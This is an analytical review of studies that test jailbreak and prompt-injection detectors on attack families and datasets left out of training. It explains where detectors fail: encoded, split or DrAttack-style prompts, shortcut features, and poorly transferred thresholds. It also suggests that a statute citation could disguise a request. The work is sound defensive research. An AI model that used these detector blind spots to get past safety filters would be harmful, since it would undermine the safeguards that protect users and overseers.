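Attackers keep inventing new ways to wrap a payload, so a detector will eventually face attack families that did not exist when it was trained. Researchers can estimate how well it will detect them with a leave-one-family-out test. They train a detector on every family except one, measure how many attacks from the missing family it catches, and repeat this with a new detector for each family.

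The test is too easy if the left-out family is nearly the same as one in training, like one of the three persuasion variants in *Beyond AUROC*, or shares its payloads with the training families. The average over families can also hide a family that the detector usually misses. A detector that catches 99% of attacks from each of four families and 5% from a fifth averages 80%, but an attacker who finds the fifth will nearly always get through.

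Leaving out a whole dataset is a different test because it also changes the topics and writing style. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes trained this way caught fewer than half of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar datasets.

### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. Let S be the old data, T the new data, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) the error rates of a classifier h on each. For every h in a class of classifiers H, such as all logistic regressions on a given embedding,

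ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in H can achieve. The distance d depends on how often two classifiers h and h′ from H disagree:

d(S, T) = 2 max | Pr_S[h ≠ h′] − Pr_T[h ≠ h′] |

where the maximum is over all pairs in H.

Suppose half of the prompts in both S and T are harmless, come from the same source, and contain no role-play or encoded text. The attacks in S all use role-play, and the attacks in T all use encoding. Rule A flags role-play, while rule B flags both role-play and encoding. The two rules agree on every prompt in S, so the training data gives no basis for choosing between them. They disagree on every attack in T, and attacks make up half of T, so d = 2 × 0.5 = 1. Rule B makes no mistakes on either set, so λ = 0. Rule A makes no mistakes on S, so its error on T is at most 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. Its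 actual error is 0.5, because it misses every encoded attack.

In other cases the problem is a high λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on the training data and the held-out family. If a small encoder can't decode Base64, an encoded soup recipe and an encoded bomb recipe will have similar embeddings. Any classifier that uses those embeddings will misclassify many of the harmless prompts or many of the harmful ones, however many examples it trains on.

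An owner can estimate a simpler version of d without knowing which prompts are attacks, by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. If its error rates on the two groups add up to e, the estimated distance is 2(1 − e). When the two groups are hard to tell apart, e is close to 1 and the distance is close to 0.

The inequality is a worst case and not a forecast. A new family can be far from the old attacks and still be on the side of the boundary that the detector flags. The guarantee is also very weak in practice. When the owner estimates d from m prompts of each kind, the limit grows by

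4 √[(2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m]

where v measures how flexible the class is (769 for logistic regression on 768 entries) and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With a million prompts of each kind and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.60. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining failures than for certifying a detector.

### Are the missing families really different?

Hawkins and colleagues left five types of jailbreak out of training, one at a time, using the fine-tuned BERT that had done best in their comparison. An attacker can claim administrator access ("sudo mode"), tell the model that it is already free of its rules ("simulated jailbreaking"), or give it a moral argument for breaking them (an ethical appeal).

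| Type left out | Examples labelled by hand | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | 112 | 96% |
| Superior model | 38 | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 34 | 96% |
| Sudo mode | 22 | 100% |
| Ethical appeal | 10 | 92% |

The AUROC was at least 0.99 for every type. With random splits, the same kind of detector caught 98.3% of jailbreaks, so leaving out a type lowered the detection rate by at most about six percentage points. Hawkins and colleagues don't report false-positive rates here either. The accuracy of at least 0.99 implies a false-positive rate of no more than about 3% if at least half of the test prompts were harmless.

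However, superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking are similar types, which Hawkins and colleagues group together as privilege escalation. When they left out one, the other two stayed in the training data, and they acknowledge that this helped. Their table gives superior model and simulated jailbreaking the same description, and Giarrusso and colleagues put sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking in a single family. A stricter test would have left out all three together. Nearly all the jailbreaks also came from Shen and colleagues' collection, so the missing type probably shared much of its vocabulary with the rest.

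It's also doubtful that each type was completely missing from training. Hawkins and colleagues labelled only some of the jailbreaks by hand and labelled the rest with BERT classifiers whose accuracies were above 80%. Accuracy at that level doesn't show that a classifier can recognise a rare type. Only 10 of at least 112 hand-labelled prompts were ethical appeals, so a classifier that never used this label would have been right more than 90% of the time. Any ethical appeals the classifier missed would have stayed in the training set. If the hand-labelled counts include altered copies, as seems likely, the ten examples may be only five distinct prompts.

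Hawkins and colleagues conclude that detectors are more likely to miss a jailbreak the more its strategy differs from those of other jailbreaks. This is plausible, but their evidence is one small jailbreak type that scored four points below the next lowest.

Another near-perfect result has a similar explanation. *AdvGuard*, the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from four left-out families, with no false positives. All four families try to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the instructions its developer has given it. A detector that recognises this goal can catch the attacks without recognising how each family disguises its requests.

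Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MechAudit-40*, tested much more varied attacks. They chose 40 methods, five in each of eight categories, which include optimised suffixes, ciphers, conversations that escalate over several turns, poisoned documents and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model's weights). Their detector takes the last prompt token's hidden states from every layer of the chatbot and compresses them. It combines a tree-based classifier's prediction with a measure of how far the prompt is from harmless ones. They tested it on five open models.

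When Guo and colleagues left one attack method at a time out of training, the detector caught 81.1% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.70%. When they left out a whole category, it still caught 78.1%, and it caught more than half of the attacks by each of the 40 methods. The category result is better evidence of generalisation than the higher scores above, because removing a category also removes a method's closest relatives. These rates still fall well short of what a large service needs. On the imagined service, the detector would catch about 780 of 1,000 daily attacks from a new category and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts a day. Guo and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

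The attacks may have their wrapping in common rather than their harm. Guo and colleagues paired each attack with a clean run of the same task. For a jailbreak, the clean run is presumably the same harmful request without the wrapping. A detector trained on such pairs learns to spot the wrapping, which a harmless prompt can have too.

### Detecting a jailbreak or predicting its success?

Probes in an earlier study appeared to generalise much worse. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the hidden states of five open chat models. When training included every method, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. They then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted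 method was typically under 70%, and many individual probes did worse than chance.

But these probes predict whether a jailbreak attempt will succeed, not whether a prompt is a jailbreak. Their positive examples are prompts that got a harmful answer, and their negative examples are an equal number of failed attempts. A perfect jailbreak detector would flag both groups and so score 50% on this test.

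The low accuracy therefore suggests that the features that make one method work don't reliably predict whether another will. It doesn't show that jailbreaks from new families go undetected. A filter can block failed jailbreaks too, so it doesn't have to solve the harder problem of predicting which ones will succeed.

A probe can do worse than guessing if it learns which methods usually work. For example, long role-play prompts might tend to succeed in the training data, while short prompts tend to fail. If the method left out of training uses short prompts, the probe will give them all low scores, and it may give the lowest scores to the ones that succeed. The requests can't explain the probe's failures, because the same 300 appeared with every method.

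Mistral's model was an exception, with consistently higher accuracy on methods left out of training. Kirch and colleagues point out that it had no safety fine-tuning. It also provided far more successful attacks to learn from, since the median method succeeded on 26% of requests with Mistral but on only 2% to 10% with the other models. With Llama-3.2-3B, even the best method worked on only 14% of requests, or about 42 prompts. A balanced test on that method would have about 84 prompts, so an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about five percentage points. Some of the variation between methods is therefore probably noise.

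### What counts as novel, and what counts as harmless?

Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, tested embedding-based random forests on "known" and "novel" jailbreaks. They trained the forests on 1,400 jailbreaks from the TrustLLM benchmark and 4,500 harmless prompts that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia text. The known jailbreaks were 269 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. The novel ones were 577 prompts written by a group of language-model agents, which had to invent new strategies starting from that collection's categories.

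They required a precision above 0.99, so the F1 scores tell us roughly what share of jailbreaks each detector caught.

| Input to the random forest | F1, known | F1, novel | Caught, known | Caught, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF word counts | 0.20 | 0.41 | 11% | 26% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embedding | 0.76 | 0.74 | 61% | 59% |
| OpenAI ada-2 embedding | 0.85 | 0.67 | 74% | 50% |
| Phi-2 attention weights | 0.86 | 0.86 | 75% | 75% |

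The ada-2 detector caught about a third fewer of the novel jailbreaks than of the known ones, but the MiniLM detector hardly changed and the word-count detector did better on the novel ones. This is less surprising given that neither test set came from the same source as the training data. The "known" jailbreaks were publicly known, but the detectors had not been trained on them. The comparison may reflect the difference between human and machine writing as much as novelty.

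The last row is Siska and Sankaran's own method. It uses attention weights from Phi-2, a small language model. These weights measure how much the model draws on each word of its safety instructions when it starts to reply. They conclude that attention generalises better than embeddings. However, they chose the wording of those instructions by comparing results on the novel jailbreaks, which probably inflates the 0.86. With another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the method scored 0.62 on both sets, below both embeddings.

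The harmless test prompts were also very easy to classify. Siska and Sankaran used 2,000 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as how old the actress who played Matilda is now. The ada-2 detector's precision of 0.99 on the known jailbreaks implies only about two false alarms in those 2,000 questions, or 0.1%. A detector could have that false-alarm rate on search questions and still flag most harmless requests for fiction or role-play.

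*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows how misleading accuracy on a random split can be, though with synthetic prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, and it was 100% accurate on a random split. When Akhi left three types of attack out of training and tested on a set where most of the attacks were of those types, accuracy fell to 75.5%. The detector caught 88.1% of attacks that split the payload into pieces for the model to reassemble, but only 18.2% of attacks in Base64 and other encodings. The third type, attacks in other languages, had only eight examples. Neither more training data nor a larger model consistently helped.

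Adding just 24 examples of split and encoded attacks to the training data seemed to solve the problem. Accuracy on the remaining attacks of these types and the harmless test prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the training data had no harmless prompts in those forms, so Akhi made 100 more encoded prompts, half of them harmless, using encodings that were not in the dataset.

| Detector | Encoded attacks flagged | Harmless encoded prompts flagged |
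|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa without the 24 examples | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| DeBERTa with the 24 examples | 96.0% | 90.7% |
| ProtectAI's second detector, as released | 98.0% | 88.0% |

With the extra examples, DeBERTa flags nearly every encoded prompt, including harmless ones. ProtectAI's detector has the same problem. It caught all 300 encoded attacks in the main test without any training on Akhi's data, but that doesn't show it can tell encoded attacks from harmless encoded prompts. If a test has no harmless prompts in the same form as the attack family left out of training, a detector can get a perfect score by flagging every prompt in that form.

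Adding harmless encoded examples to the training data would fix this if DeBERTa's embeddings reflect the meaning of encoded requests, but it's unclear whether they do. If they don't, λ is large and the detector has to either miss the encoded attacks or block the harmless encoded prompts.

### One threshold for every family

A detector can perfectly separate an attack family left out of training from harmless prompts and still catch none of the attacks if its threshold is too high. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) describe what seems to be such a case. They trained boosted trees on frozen embeddings from a small search encoder, using 13,000 harmful prompts that people had written to attack a chatbot and 13,000 harmless ones. They then tested the detector on three attack families absent from the training data.

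At the default threshold of 0.25, the detector caught all 60 attacks with GCG-style suffixes, probably because the harmful request was still in plain English. It also caught all 100 Base64 attacks when a separate program decoded them first, but only 7% without that program. It caught none of the 60 DrAttack prompts, which break a request into parts and place them in harmless-looking text.

When Ahmed and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.03, the detector caught all 60 DrAttack prompts, reportedly without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. If so, its AUROC for this family is 1, and reporting only AUROC would hide its complete failure at the default threshold.

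The exact figures are unreliable, though. Ahmed and colleagues report that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, but their precision and recall at the default threshold imply that about 124 of the 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.25. They also write that most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023. If so, a threshold of 0.03 would miss most of those prompts.

Even with correct figures, the result at the 0.03 threshold would not be a fair leave-one-family-out result, because Ahmed and colleagues chose that threshold after examining the DrAttack scores. They suggest using the lower threshold for prompts with signs of DrAttack, such as claiming an educational purpose. This could help with DrAttack, but no one can write such a rule for an attack family they haven't seen.

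*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports a stricter test of thresholds, for detectors that don't use embeddings. The researchers tuned the threshold on harmless prompts and all but one attack family, then applied it to the left-out family. Average F1 scores were between about 0.45 and 0.51. It's hard to say how much of the weakness comes from the threshold and how much from the detectors without the scores for a threshold tuned on the left-out family.

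A detector's owner can avoid tuning the threshold to particular attacks by setting it using only harmless prompts, which are available in advance. This fixes the false-positive rate as long as future harmless prompts resemble the sample, but the owner won't know what share of a new attack family the detector will catch until those attacks arrive.

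## What do detectors learn in place of the attack?

Akhi's fine-tuned encoder flagged nearly every encoded prompt because all the encoded prompts in its training data were attacks. Encoding was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with attacks.

The dataset a prompt comes from can act as a shortcut in the same way. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 jailbreaks from Reddit and 1,000 harmless prompts from an archive of office emails. The rule "flag anything that doesn't begin with 'Subject:'" classifies all 2,000 correctly. If the developer sets aside a random fifth for testing, the rule gets all of those right too. It fails only when a jailbreak begins with "Subject:" or a harmless prompt doesn't.

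Large collections usually gather jailbreaks and harmless prompts separately. *SoK* (2025) introduced JailbreakDB, which has 445,752 jailbreaks from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14. Researchers also often test detectors on prompts from the same sources as the training data. Kadali and Papalexakis trained their classifiers on the jackhhao dataset, whose jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, then tested their layer-skipping defence on prompts from that collection.

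### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-dataset-out test works like a leave-one-family-out test, but holds out a whole dataset each time. The detector may have been trained on similar kinds of attack, but not on any from that dataset.

Fomin ran this test on the 105,000 prompts in the 18 datasets described earlier, after merging two datasets that both involve extracting a password. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only attacks, five only harmless prompts, and six both. The main detector was a logistic regression on a final-layer hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B.

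The detector's AUROC was 0.996 with five-fold cross-validation, but 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn. For Gemma-3-27B, AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920, and for two smaller Qwen models it fell from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829. The reported gaps range from 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the AUROCs for the smallest model imply 16.9. Cross-validation scores were nearly perfect for all four detectors, so they gave no indication that the Qwen detectors would do much worse than the other two on held-out datasets.

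The results for Llama also varied a lot between datasets. The table shows ten of the 17, all at a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Share malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 100% | 42.8% |
| yanismiraoui | jailbreaks in several languages | 100% | 55.8% |
| BIPIA | injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% |
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks and injections | 50% | 69.1% |
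| WildJailbreak | jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 100% | 79.4% |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% |
| InjecAgent | injections in tool results | 100% | 98.9% |
| Enron | office emails | 0% | 82.6% |
| Dolly | ordinary instructions | 0% | 99.6% |

For a dataset with only attacks, accuracy is the true-positive rate, so the detector missed more than half of HarmBench. For a dataset with only harmless prompts, accuracy is one minus the false-positive rate, so the detector flagged 17.4% of ordinary office emails but only 0.4% of Dolly. The WildJailbreak accuracy is worse than it looks, since flagging every prompt would score about 91%.

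The failures don't follow the type of attack either. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but their detection rates differ by 48 points. The Llama detector easily caught the attacks in InjecAgent, while the detector built on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on a dataset with and without examples from it in the training data. Accuracy on Mosscap fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when its examples were left out of training. On safeguard, a mixed dataset, it fell from 97.9% to 96.7%.

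A detector can get a perfect score on Mosscap by recognising the system prompt, whatever the user wrote. All of Mosscap's prompts come with the same system prompt, which tells the chatbot to guard the password "LIGHTHOUSE", and the benchmark has no harmless prompts with those instructions. Prompt Guard 2 flagged every Mosscap prompt, perhaps for this reason. Testing it on harmless questions with the same system prompt would show whether it was responding to the attack.

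### What pooling does to AUROC

Part of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 may come from how Fomin combines the scores, rather than from poor generalisation. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, a different classifier scores each dataset. Fomin then computes a single AUROC from the pooled scores, which compares attacks scored by one classifier with harmless prompts scored by another.

Suppose one classifier, trained without a certain set of attacks, scores those attacks 0.3 and 0.4 and would score harmless prompts 0.1 and 0.2. Another, trained without a certain set of harmless prompts, scores those prompts 0.5 and 0.6 and would score attacks 0.8 and 0.9. Each classifier ranks every attack above every harmless prompt. But pooling the held-out scores puts both attacks below both harmless prompts, so the pooled AUROC is 0.

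There is reason to expect errors in this direction, because removing a set of attacks from training reduces the share of attacks in the training data, which tends to lower the classifier's scores on the held-out attacks. Removing harmless prompts tends to raise its scores on the held-out harmless prompts. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, demonstrated the effect on random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5. When they left out one example at a time and pooled the scores, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23.

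In Fomin's benchmark, leaving out Mosscap lowers the share of malicious training prompts from 47% to 41%, and leaving out Dolly raises it to 52%. Fomin gives both classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this bias. The classifiers' scores still aren't on the same scale, though, as the best threshold was 0.01 for BIPIA and 0.73 for jayavibhav. In cross-validation, all five classifiers train on almost the same mixture, so pooling their scores does little harm. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the gap, but it's hard to say by how much.

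The gap also appears without pooling. On jayavibhav, where a single classifier scores both the attacks and the harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% with examples from the dataset in training and 69.1% without them. The choice of threshold explains little of this drop, because the best possible one would have raised F1 by less than a point. Some of the drop could come from labelling, if jayavibhav's creators defined "malicious" differently from the creators of the other datasets.

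*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation by Gate AI that directly tests whether thresholds transfer. The evaluation fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate and checks whether it still works on held-out datasets.

### Searching for the shortcuts

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. For Llama, the list has 131,072 entries, of which about 47 are nonzero for a typical token. Each entry, or feature, is supposed to correspond to one recognisable idea, such as role-play or chemistry.

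A logistic regression on these features identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. On the original final-layer hidden states, its accuracy was 89.1%. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. A detector could therefore use the dataset a prompt came from as a shortcut, although this doesn't show that any detector does. The datasets also differ in ways that matter for detection, such as whether the prompts ask about weapons or cooking.

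Fomin then measured how much each feature's weight in the detector depends on any single dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0. Leaving out a single dataset usually lowers the weight to about 1.9, but leaving out jayavibhav lowers it to 0.1, so the feature's retention is 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05. If the retention is negative, the weight has changed sign, and a feature that counted towards "attack" now counts towards "harmless".

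Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). For Llama, lowering the cutoff to 0.3 reduces the share to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 56%.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut in the ordinary sense. Mosscap contributed more of the 14 than most datasets, and it is nearly the only source of password-extraction attacks. A feature that detects these attacks would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though the attacks are real.

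Deleting the shortcut features barely changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Other features probably carry the same information. If thirty features respond to some aspect of email layout, deleting one or two won't stop a detector from recognising emails.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

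Fomin tried seven interventions to make classifiers work on sources missing from the training data, six on Llama and the last on Gemma. The changes below are in percentage points and seem to refer to accuracy, although the paper compares them with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train a network whose internal vectors don't reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
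| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Delete 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Unsurprisingly, changing the prompts' weights failed. If every prompt with the password-guarding instructions is an attack, giving those prompts more or less weight doesn't provide a harmless example for comparison, so the developer needs new data.

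Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset, then deleted the 16 directions in the hidden states that this classifier relied on most before training the detector. Detection of LLMail, a set of malicious emails, rose by 21.4 points, but detection of InjecAgent fell by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions changed detection by only −0.02 on average. So the directions that identify a dataset also help to identify attacks. This makes sense, because an instruction hidden in a tool's output is both a sign that a prompt comes from InjecAgent and a large part of what makes it an attack.

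Fomin didn't tune these methods exhaustively, and a better version of one of them might help more.

### Comparison with text guardrails

Fomin also compared the probe with three text-based alternatives: Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and an ordinary Llama model instructed to judge each prompt. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the other detector's false-positive rate on harmless datasets. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught.

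| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama as judge | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 |
| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 |

Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many indirect injections as the probe and more than twice as many jailbreaks, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction that probes lead all three on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates. The 0.4% setting is also the most relevant one for a large service, because a false-positive rate of 3% would mean about 30,000 false alarms on the imagined service, compared with about 4,000 at 0.4%.

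The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the probe, which had no training examples from the dataset it was tested on, whereas the other detectors' developers may have used some of these public datasets.

### Harmful questions and recipes for bread

Wang and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion. They trained classifiers on the final-layer hidden state of each prompt's last token in seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when they combined one malicious dataset with one harmless dataset and tested on 20% of the same data.

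They then trained on Alpaca's ordinary instructions plus one of two malicious sets, and tested on three datasets not used in training. The table shows the range across the seven models.

| Malicious training data | Accuracy, same sources | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 79.2–87.6% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 89.0–95.2% |

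Larger models did no better. The 0% was for Gemma-3-27B, the bigger of the two Gemma models.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were responding to wording, and ran three further experiments. In the first, they replaced the hidden states with counts of words and short phrases. A naive Bayes classifier, which classifies a text by how common each of its words and phrases is in each class, was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar sources, and usually above 95%. This shows that the familiar-source test is easy, but the probes may have reached the same answers without relying on the same words.

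Next, GPT-4o rewrote the malicious prompts to make them harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes flagged between 0% and 17%.

The third experiment used the harmless prompts from XSTest, which sound alarming but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

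### Did the probes learn to recognise questions?

Wang and colleagues conclude that "superficial pattern-learning is inherent to the probing paradigm". Their experiments are good evidence that the probes they tested relied on superficial patterns. But they trained each probe on one malicious source and one harmless source, and shortcuts are most likely in that setup, whatever the embedding contains.

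One likely shortcut is to distinguish questions from commands. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca consists largely of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". AdvBench also contains commands, such as the earlier request for ways to get firearms illegally. A probe that had learned to treat commands as harmless would miss most of AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues also found support for this explanation in the same paper when they trained probes on the first layer, where the last token's vector can contain little information about the rest of the prompt. With Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval as training data, these probes were still 94% to 98% accurate on familiar sources. The last token itself probably reveals the source, which could happen if, for example, prompts in one dataset ended with a question mark and those in the other with a full stop.

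The probes can't be relying only on whether a prompt is a question, because Dolly contains many harmless questions and the probes allowed most of Dolly. But a probe can combine several traits. Suppose an embedding records three traits with equal strength: whether the prompt is a question, whether its subject sounds alarming, and whether its style matches the malicious training source. Every training attack has all three traits, and every harmless training prompt has none. A classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from both groups will weight the traits equally and, counting each trait as 1, flag any prompt with a total above 1.5.

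| Prompt | Question | Alarming subject | Source's style | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | flag |
| Harmless training prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | allow |
| Harmful command from AdvBench | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | allow |
| Harmless question from Dolly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | allow |
| Training attack rewritten about bread | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | flag |
| The same after paraphrasing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | allow |
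| "How can I kill a Python process?" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | flag |

This invented classifier reproduces the study's main results, including the complete failure on harmful commands, even though its embedding records the alarming subject and the classifier gives that trait as much weight as any other. The classifier couldn't learn from its training data that the subject matters and the form doesn't. A detection rate of 0% on HarmBench therefore shows that the training data were too narrow, not that the hidden states lack the information, or even that the probe ignored it.

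The rewritten prompts are also an especially hard test for these probes, because each one is a close copy of an attack, often with only a word or two changed, and the training data contained no harmless close copies. Wang and colleagues don't report what happened when they paraphrased the original harmful requests. If the probes stopped flagging the paraphrases too, that would confirm that style mattered more than content.

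Form alone is a less likely explanation for the XSTest result. The result suggests that the probes were partly responding to alarming words when they appeared to detect an alarming subject.

It's also unclear how far these results apply to jailbreaks. Despite its name, JailbreakBench supplied plain harmful requests here, and the other datasets mostly contain the same kind. The text that a jailbreak wraps around a request gives a detector more to work with than a one-line request does, but it also creates more opportunities to learn shortcuts, such as treating all role-play as an attack.

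### Do broader training data help?

The two studies share a model, Llama-3.1-8B, and two test sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, so their results can be roughly compared. Wang and colleagues trained each probe with one source of malicious data. Depending on the source, the probes caught 7.5% or 29.0% of HarmBench and 15.2% or 41.7% of AdvBench. Fomin's probes, trained on 16 datasets, caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench.

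Much of the improvement seems to come from having one similar dataset in training rather than from variety in general. When Fomin left out HarmBench and AdvBench together, detection across the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, only slightly better than the best result on either set from a single malicious source. Leaving out both jailbreak datasets lowered detection only from 70.8% to 69.8%, so neither had helped much with the other.

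*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) found a similar pattern in probes that detect harmful replies rather than harmful prompts. Probes trained on one kind of real conversation had a median AUROC of only 0.75 on the other kinds, but about 10 examples of a given kind were typically enough to get half of the possible improvement on that kind. If prompts behave the same way, a developer should add a few examples from many sources before adding thousands from one.

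### What the hidden states contain

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence against the strongest reading of their title. When they asked three of the chat models whether prompts were malicious, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They take this to mean that the models understand harmfulness but probes fail to use that understanding. The result is suggestive, but these datasets are also easy to tell apart by vocabulary, so asking the models about XSTest or the rewritten prompts would have been a better test of understanding.

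A model may also not work out whether a prompt is harmful until it has to. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's prompt, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They then trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of this instruction. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on nine datasets with attacks, this raised the mean AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen.

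For Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised AUROC nearly as much as naming the real classes did. But naming the real classes helped more when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the real names raised the share of attacks caught with Llama by an average of 19.6 points, while the meaningless labels lowered it by 8.4.

Without the added instruction, the three models' probes had AUROCs between 0.917 and 0.960 on WildJailbreak, but caught only 8% to 18% of the jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate. With the instruction, they caught 19% to 43%. David and Fomin warn that differences in scale between separately trained probes affect the absolute figures, so the improvements are more reliable than the figures themselves.

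Detection also depends on which token's hidden state the probe reads. On HarmBench, Fomin's probe caught 42.8% of requests when it read the last token of the user's message and 65.0% when it read the last token before the model's reply, a bigger gain than any of the seven remedies achieved overall. But the same change cut detection of LLMail's malicious emails from 71.4% to 29.1%. A probe's failure at one token is therefore weak evidence about what the model represents at other tokens.

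### Training on prompts that share the same words

If detectors use vocabulary as a shortcut, the obvious remedy is to train them on harmful and harmless prompts that share the same vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) did this using all 450 prompts in XSTest, which pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with a question about killing a person. The paper trained probes on four base models and ran each test on a type of prompt left out of training.

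Linear probes on the hidden states had AUROCs from 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. So the hidden states contain information about harm that word and character counts don't capture, and a linear probe can find it with a few hundred well-chosen examples.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, which other researchers built in a different way. The probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos also found that a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

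*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a stronger dependence on words. Removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of several probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information left would score 0.5, whereas a score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the harmless prompt above the malicious one in more than 90% of pairs. The two groups must therefore still have differed in some way that affected the scores. In a small pilot, training on malicious and harmless prompts with shared vocabulary made the probes more robust.

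Developers are starting to build such pairs into training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose training set includes harmless counterparts to harmful prompts on the same topics. A prompt about making chlorine gas might have a counterpart about its history or the laws that cover it. Each counterpart takes one of nine approved angles and names four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or other references. The pairs should stop the classifier from flagging every mention of chlorine gas. However, if few of the harmful prompts cite anything real, the classifier could learn to treat citations as a sign that a prompt is harmless, and an attacker could then disguise a request by mentioning a statute.

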